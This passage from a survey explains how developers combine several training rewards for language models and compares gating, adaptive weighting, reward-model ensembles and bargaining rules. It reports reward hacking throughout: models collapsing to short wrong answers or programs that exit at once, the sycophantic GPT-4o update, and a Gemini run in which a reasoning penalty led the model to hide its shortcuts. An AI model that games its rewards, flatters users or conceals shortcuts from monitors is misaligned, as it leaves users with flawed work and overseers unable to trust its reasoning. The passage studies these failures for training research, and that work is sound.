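A third approach required only that at least half the responses be short. Once more than half were, the method cut the weight on brevity to zero within about twenty steps and trained on correctness alone. Qwen3-4B still ended with nine-token guesses and a pass@4 of 0.222. By then the model had stopped writing solutions, so training on correctness could only reinforce guesses that happened to be right. Lu and Jiang's model similarly collapsed to one-token responses. Any rule that raises a reward's weight after its average has fallen, including the Nash product of averages, faces this problem.

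### Gating on correctness

Li and colleagues' own method, *trust-anchored gating*, makes one reward a condition for the others. The developer, or an automatic test, picks a main reward, called the anchor. With one side reward, the training reward is

$$R_{\text{main}}\;\frac{1 + \lambda R_{\text{side}}}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer earns ½, and a correct short answer earns 1. Unlike the sum, this rule gives a wrong answer no reward for being short. It still rewards a correct long answer, which the minimum does not, so training has successes to reinforce early on. In their three-action model, Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update then drives the policy to the worked solution from any starting point, provided $\rho$ is above zero and $\eta$ is below one.

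In their paper on GDPO, Liu and colleagues had already suggested making easy rewards conditional. Li and colleagues add the theorem, the comparison with other rules and a way to choose the anchor. On Qwen3-4B, gating shortened responses by 44% compared with training on correctness alone, but lowered pass@4 from 0.634 to 0.581. The result did not depend much on $\lambda$. For $\lambda$ between 0.25 and 4, accuracy on the smaller Qwen model stayed between 0.25 and 0.28, while the sum reached 0.12.

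The pattern was the same for programming, where the main reward was for passing all tests and the side reward was for finishing in under 60 milliseconds. Pass@4 on Qwen3-4B was 0.593 with the main reward alone, 0.350 with the sum and 0.595 with gating. When the side reward required finishing in under 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did, the sum led the model to write programs that exit immediately, and pass@4 fell to 0.108, compared with 0.585 under gating.

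To choose the anchor, the method trains a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps and picks the reward whose copy has moved least from the starting model. The idea is that a shortcut usually means writing text that the starting model almost never writes. The distance is the KL divergence per token, measured on the trained copy's own responses because the starting model's responses rarely contain the shortcut. Brevity would have looked like the safer anchor on Qwen3-4B if the distance had been measured on the starting model's responses, at 0.15 compared with 0.68 for correctness. The side rewards moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as correctness did when measured on the copies' responses, so the test picked correctness every time.

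Gating protects only against exploits of the side rewards. With C, D and H from the first example and $\lambda = 1$, gating on harmlessness gives C a reward of 0.72 and H a reward of 0, but gating on helpfulness gives H a reward of 5. Li and colleagues acknowledge that staying close to the starting model does not guarantee that a reward matches what the developer wants, and that their method doesn't handle several rewards of equal standing. The second limitation is serious for anyone who wants to use bargaining rules for fairness. If the rewards represent two groups of people, it is hard to justify counting one group's approval only when the other group approves.

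### Changing the weights as scores change

*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of collapse with three equally weighted rewards, for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40 of one mathematics run, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, as the model shifted to short, well-formatted wrong answers. Such an answer earns 2, while a correct answer that satisfies neither of the other rewards earns 1.

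Their method, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights from recent scores. With the default settings and apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

$$w_i \;\propto\; \log\!\big(1 + e^{5(\bar\mu - \mu_i)}\big)\,\Big(1 + \frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\Big)\,\log\!\big(1 + e^{-5\Delta_i}\big)$$

where $\mu_i$ is reward $i$'s recent average, $\bar\mu$ is the mean of these averages, $\sigma_i$ is the reward's spread and $\Delta_i$ is its latest change. A reward gets more weight if it is lower than the others, more variable or no longer improving.

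The Nash product of averages also favors lagging rewards. At step 40, with gains measured from zero and weights scaled to sum to three, it would give accuracy a weight of about 2.5 and the other two rewards 0.24 each. AMRP would give accuracy about 2.9 and the others 0.06 each, assuming that scores are 0 or 1 and have stopped changing. Under either set of weights, a correct answer in the wrong format earns far more than a well-formatted wrong one.

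The table gives Qwen3-4B's average scores on three sets of mathematics problems, out of 100.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| Equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Higher for low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 |
| Higher for improving scores | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |

Giving more weight to low-scoring rewards is the closest of these methods to the Nash product, although the formula may differ. The model's accuracy was 6 points higher than with equal weights but still 12 points lower than before training.

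The best row depends on the rule and the disagreement point. With zero as the disagreement point, both the sum and the Nash product rank "higher for improving scores" first and AMRP below even equal weights. With the starting model as the disagreement point, AMRP is the only method that improves all three rewards, so only AMRP is acceptable under the Nash product. This choice of disagreement point would have revealed the hacking in this case, because accuracy fell below its starting value.

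Yuan and colleagues also tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other rewards, which raised accuracy only to 45.9. But with these weights, a correct answer that satisfies neither of the other rewards gets the same total reward as a short, well-formatted wrong one. A larger fixed weight on accuracy might have done better, so the comparison doesn't show that weights have to adapt.

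Much of AMRP's advantage also depends on the training algorithm. With equal weights, accuracy was 37.5 under GRPO, 52.5 under GDPO and 54.3 under PPO. AMRP added 23 points under GRPO, 5 under GDPO and 3 under PPO. Favoring low scores helped under GRPO and slightly under PPO, but lowered accuracy by 10 points under GDPO.

The method mattered least when the rewards were closely related. In a test with learned scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, AMRP raised the average score by only about half a point out of 100. The same reward model scored responses in both training and evaluation, so this test could not show whether the language model had learned to exploit that reward model.

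### Several reward models for one quality

The rule that combines scores also affects how well an ensemble of reward models for one quality guards against errors. Suppose five helpfulness models each give an honest response a score of 1, while an exploit gets 10 from one of them and 0 from the rest. The exploit has the higher average, 2 to 1, but the honest response ranks higher under the minimum, the product and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. If all five models give the exploit a score of 3, however, every rule selects it.

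Coste and colleagues argued in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking. One method they studied was maximin, which maximizes the lowest score given by any model in the ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists the other objectives in this line of work as the plain average and scores weighted by uncertainty.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning five separately pretrained copies of T5, a 2020 language model, with five random seeds each. They then grouped the reward models into ensembles of five. When an ensemble of separately pretrained models chose the best of several summaries by average score, its choice beat the starting model's summary 90% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single models.

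In one study, taking the minimum score across reward models worked worse overall than the alternatives. It slightly beat the average only for smaller reward models on one summarization task. Using the minimum required fixing each model's zero point first, so training included a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

The ensembles failed where their members made the same mistakes. Language models trained for helpfulness began to write about half their answers as lists, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data were lists. Summarization models trained for quality doubled the length of their summaries, while those trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues found that every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so taking the average or minimum of the members' scores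 could not remove them.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that when developers average the scores of $n$ independently trained reward models, the resulting policy's true reward converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ as $n$ grows. It converges to the true reward of the ideal policy if the models are right on average, but to the true reward of a policy trained on the biased score if they share a bias. Their theorem covers the average but not the minimum. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) follows Coste and colleagues in using the minimum, after centering each ensemble member's scores on data that member did not train on.

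Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much correlated models are worth. If $J$ models have errors with the same variance and an average correlation of $\rho$ (a different quantity from Li and colleagues' $\rho$), averaging them reduces the error variance as much as this number of independent models would:

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

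In the tests, four models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.8 independent ones.

When a developer picks the best of $K$ responses, the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, leaving out errors that are the same for every response to a prompt. Here $v$ measures the size of the error averaged across the models, and equals its variance if the errors are normal. For 32 responses and an error variance of one per model, the bound is 2.63 points with one model, 2.15 with four models of this kind, and 1.32 with four independent models.

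A small comparison of combining rules used five reward models to choose among 32 answers from a weak language model to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Taking the minimum score picked a correct answer for 13 problems, taking the average did so for 12, and using the best single model did so for 9. The minimum should have had a clearer advantage if large errors confined to one reward model were common, but the sample is too small to rule out that they are.

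Disagreement within an ensemble doesn't reveal errors that all its models share. If every model adds half a point for using a list, their scores look the same as they would if lists were half a point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that these cases can't be distinguished from the scores alone, so the developer needs an outside measure of quality. But that measure has its own errors, and subtracting it from every model's score makes them look like errors that the models share. Two outside measures with unrelated errors would solve this, but they are hard to find. The two that Afrin and Shihab compared had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where developers depend most on learned reward models.

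## How AI developers report combining rewards

The formulas that large developers publish are mostly sums, often with conditions that stop one reward from making up for failure on another. Liu and colleagues, who developed GDPO at Nvidia, say the general approach is to add up all the rewards and apply GRPO to the total. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 uses a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

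### Sums with conditions attached

Nvidia gives unusually exact details for its Nemotron language models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a stage in which a reward model compares 16 responses to each prompt and scores their helpfulness from 1 to 5. It judges only the final answers, and the reasoning that the language model wrote before them quickly grew longer. Nvidia therefore added two rewards for brevity:

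$$R_i = R_i^{\text{base}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{think}} + 0.5\,\tilde w_i^{\text{answer}}$$

Here $R_i^{\text{base}}$ is the helpfulness score, and the tilde means the group's average has been subtracted. Before that subtraction, $w_i$ is 1 for the shortest text in the group, 0 for the longest, and proportionally in between for the rest.

This is a weighted sum in which length, but not helpfulness, is divided by its range. The length scores in a group therefore spread over half a point whether its reasoning runs from 1,000 to 1,100 tokens or from 1,000 to 10,000. The choice between two responses can also depend on a third that nobody would pick. If the only reasoning lengths in a group are 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, the shorter response leads by 0.5 points on length. Adding a response with 11,000 tokens of reasoning cuts that lead to 0.05.

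Nvidia also adds a bonus of 0.5 for the shortest reasoning and another 0.5 for the shortest answer, but only if the response's helpfulness is at or above the group's 80th percentile. This threshold doesn't apply to the length adjustment, which gives a response that is shortest in both parts one point more than a response that is longest in both. The shorter response can therefore receive a higher total reward with a helpfulness score of 3.2 than the longer one with 4.0. Nvidia reports that responses became 30% less verbose during training without losing accuracy. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses both the length adjustment and the bonus.

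### Helpfulness times safety

OpenAI has published a product. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a training method used for GPT-5 that scores each response to a safety-related prompt for helpfulness $h_i$ and safety $s_i$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$r_i = h_i \cdot s_i$$

Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores gives the Nash product for a single response, with (0, 0) as the disagreement point. The zero points are less arbitrary than those of reward models fitted to comparisons, because a safety score of 0 means a severe or definite violation of OpenAI's content policy. Capping the helpfulness score at 1 also keeps a large overestimate from dominating the product.

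A refusal that scored zero for helpfulness would earn the same reward as a dangerous answer. OpenAI avoids this by counting indirect help, such as a clear explanation and safer alternatives, towards $h_i$. The scores below are invented.

| Response | Helpfulness, safety | Product | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Curt refusal | 0.1, 1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.10 |
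| Useful answer with a borderline violation | 0.8, 0.65 | **0.52** | 1.45 | **0.65** |
| General overview, fully within policy | 0.5, 1 | 0.50 | **1.50** | 0.50 |

Maximin and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule both maximize the lowest score here, since the ideal point is (1, 1). Like the product, they choose the borderline violation, while the equally weighted sum chooses the overview. The method's stated aim is to maximize helpfulness while strictly following the safety policy, but the product disregards helpfulness only when the safety score is zero. Above zero, helpfulness can compensate for a minor violation. A hard constraint of $s_i = 1$ would choose the overview.

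OpenAI compared two otherwise matched models, one trained to refuse and one trained with a new method that multiplies the reward scores. The new method improved safety on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and left it about the same on plainly benign and plainly malicious ones. But the models also learned from different example answers before reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

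### Prohibitions that override the task

*What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes further training of an Nvidia model on tasks that include using software tools. The reward is normally the share $c$ of required criteria that the model meets, less a term for prohibited content. If the model breaks a prohibition on changing its environment or causes a side effect that nobody requested, the reward becomes

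$$R = 0.25\,c - 0.25$$

If the model tries to reach the software that runs the test environment, or to inject instructions into it, its reward is −0.25 whatever else it achieves.

This override is outside the four rules. A run that breaks a prohibition earns at most zero, but unlike a product, the formula still gives violators different scores depending on how much of the task they complete. A large weight differs from an override because other terms can outweigh it. Nvidia trained the reward model for Nemotron 3 Nano with a sum in which a formatting error subtracts 10 points and the other errors can together subtract 13, so a badly formatted but otherwise perfect judgment can still score higher than a well-formatted one with enough other errors.

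An override that sets a response's reward to 0 when it breaks a prohibition does not limit how often the model breaks one. Suppose a cautious policy always meets 40% of the criteria and never breaks a prohibition, so it averages 0.4. A reckless policy meets every criterion but breaks a prohibition in half its responses, so it averages 0.5, and training favors the reckless policy. A developer who wants violations to be rare needs a larger penalty or a separate limit on their frequency.

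### Combining tasks through the training data

If rewards for mathematics, programming and safety never apply to the same response, developers can combine them by choosing how many prompts of each kind to train on. *Nemotron 3 Nano* keeps the proportion of each domain the same in every batch. If $q_d$ is domain $d$'s share of the prompts and $u_d$ its average reward, the overall average is $\sum_d q_d u_d$, so the proportions act as weights in a weighted sum. GRPO's rescaling changes how strongly each domain affects an update, but the developer still sets these proportions in advance.

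When a model is trained on one domain after another, the outcome depends on the order. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable and less prone to reward hacking than the company's earlier practice of training in separate stages. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reports that including responses without written reasoning in the human-preference stage slightly improved some benchmarks, but damaged instruction following so much that the model could not fully recover its earlier gains.

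Training on everything at once has its own problem, because each domain supplies fewer examples per batch as the number of domains grows. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) therefore adds a second step. Nvidia trains more than ten specialist models, called teachers, and then trains one student to imitate the relevant teacher on each prompt. When the student learns from its own current responses, the objective is equivalent to

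$$\max_\theta\; -\sum_i \lambda_i\; \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mathcal{D}_i}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)\,\|\,\pi^{T_i}(\cdot\mid q)\big]\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_i$ is the set of prompts for teacher $i$, $\pi^{T_i}$ is that teacher's policy and $\lambda_i$ is its weight.

This is another weighted sum, but the weights may matter less than usual because a sufficiently flexible student could match every teacher on that teacher's own prompts. The ideal point would then be attainable, and all four rules would choose it. Conflicts between domains remain only to the extent that learning one interferes with learning another. But this method leaves any conflict between rewards within a domain to the training of that domain's teacher.

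### What the published accounts leave open

The developers don't present any of these formulas as a named bargaining solution. OpenAI's formula multiplies rewards and so has the same form as the Nash rule, but OpenAI gives the practical reason that a response must be both helpful and safe to earn a high reward. These examples come from too few companies to establish that no developer uses a bargaining solution by name.

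Many descriptions of training are too general to show which rule the developer used. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for example, mentions human preference data and new reinforcement learning techniques for multi-step reasoning, a description compatible with any of the four rules. A developer who publishes no formula may be using a plain sum, or may consider the formula a trade secret. Even published weights are hard to interpret without the units of the rewards and the stage at which the developer combines them.

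### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how this happened.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of the model's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, said this was the first time the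 company had added such a reward, and considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. It went ahead even though some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, and its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The user trial was a poor safeguard because such trials partly measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same signal OpenAI had added to training.

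OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, so the company changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a release.

OpenAI writes that the "relative weighting" of its reward signals shapes the model's behavior. This suggests a weighted sum, but OpenAI gives neither the formula nor the weights. If OpenAI used a sum, the main reward could have lost influence even with its weight unchanged, because methods such as GRPO normalize only the total reward.

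We can only infer what the other rules would have done. In an invented example, the previous model scores 0.60 on the main reward and 0.50 on user feedback, and OpenAI can release either an honest update that scores (0.80, 0.54) or a flattering one that scores (0.65, 0.90). The table measures gains from the previous model for every rule except the sum.

| Rule | Honest update | Flattering update | Change needed to select the honest update |
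|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.67 | **0.78** | Weight on user feedback below 0.29 |
| Nash product | 0.008 | **0.020** | Exponent on user feedback below 0.38, or main disagreement score above 0.63 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky (smallest fraction) | 0.10 | **0.25** | Main disagreement score above 0.63 |
| Maximin | 0.04 | **0.05** | Main disagreement score above 0.61 |

All four rules select the flattering update. The three bargaining rules do so because they treat user feedback as a party that deserves a share of the improvement, and the honest update raises the user-feedback reward very little. OpenAI probably meant the feedback to be extra evidence of whether answers were good, not a separate interest to satisfy.

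With the previous model as the disagreement point, the three bargaining rules would have blocked the update if flattery had pushed the main score below 0.60. But in an average, other gains can offset the loss from flattery. In the example, fresher data might raise the main score by 0.10 while flattery lowers it by 0.05, for a net gain of 0.05.

A separate reward for avoiding sycophancy would have been more useful. With the previous model as the disagreement point, the bargaining rules would have ruled out any update that made sycophancy worse on average. A weighted sum could still favor a more sycophantic model if user feedback improved enough, unless OpenAI added a constraint. Fitting the weights to users' choices could increase this risk, since Williams found that doing so gave avoiding sycophancy a negative weight.

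User feedback also combines judgments from people who want different things. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledges that a single default personality cannot suit all of the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week. Fitting separate rewards to groups of users might reveal who dislikes flattery, but the reward for a group that likes flattery would still encourage it.

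### The Gemini 4 Argon penalty

Some errors cannot be fixed by changing the reward weights. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

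During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were about four times as many unmentioned hacks at the end of training as at the start. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so Google attributes the decline in the first run to the penalty.

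No combining rule fixes this. Suppose a response earns one point for passing the task's tests and another for not mentioning a shortcut. A response that takes a shortcut and admits it scores (1, 0), while one that takes the same shortcut silently scores (1, 1). The sum, the Nash product, maximin and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule all rank the silent response higher, because none of them penalizes a response for scoring higher on one reward and the same on the other. An honest solution that passes the tests also scores (1, 1), so the penalty for mentioning shortcuts gives the model no reason to prefer that solution to a silent shortcut.

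Reducing the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 would slow the learning but leave the ranking unchanged. Only a weight of zero would remove the incentive to hide shortcuts. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's helpfulness and safety scores likewise depend only on the prompt and the final response. Nemotron 3 Nano's length reward applies to the reasoning but measures only how long it is.
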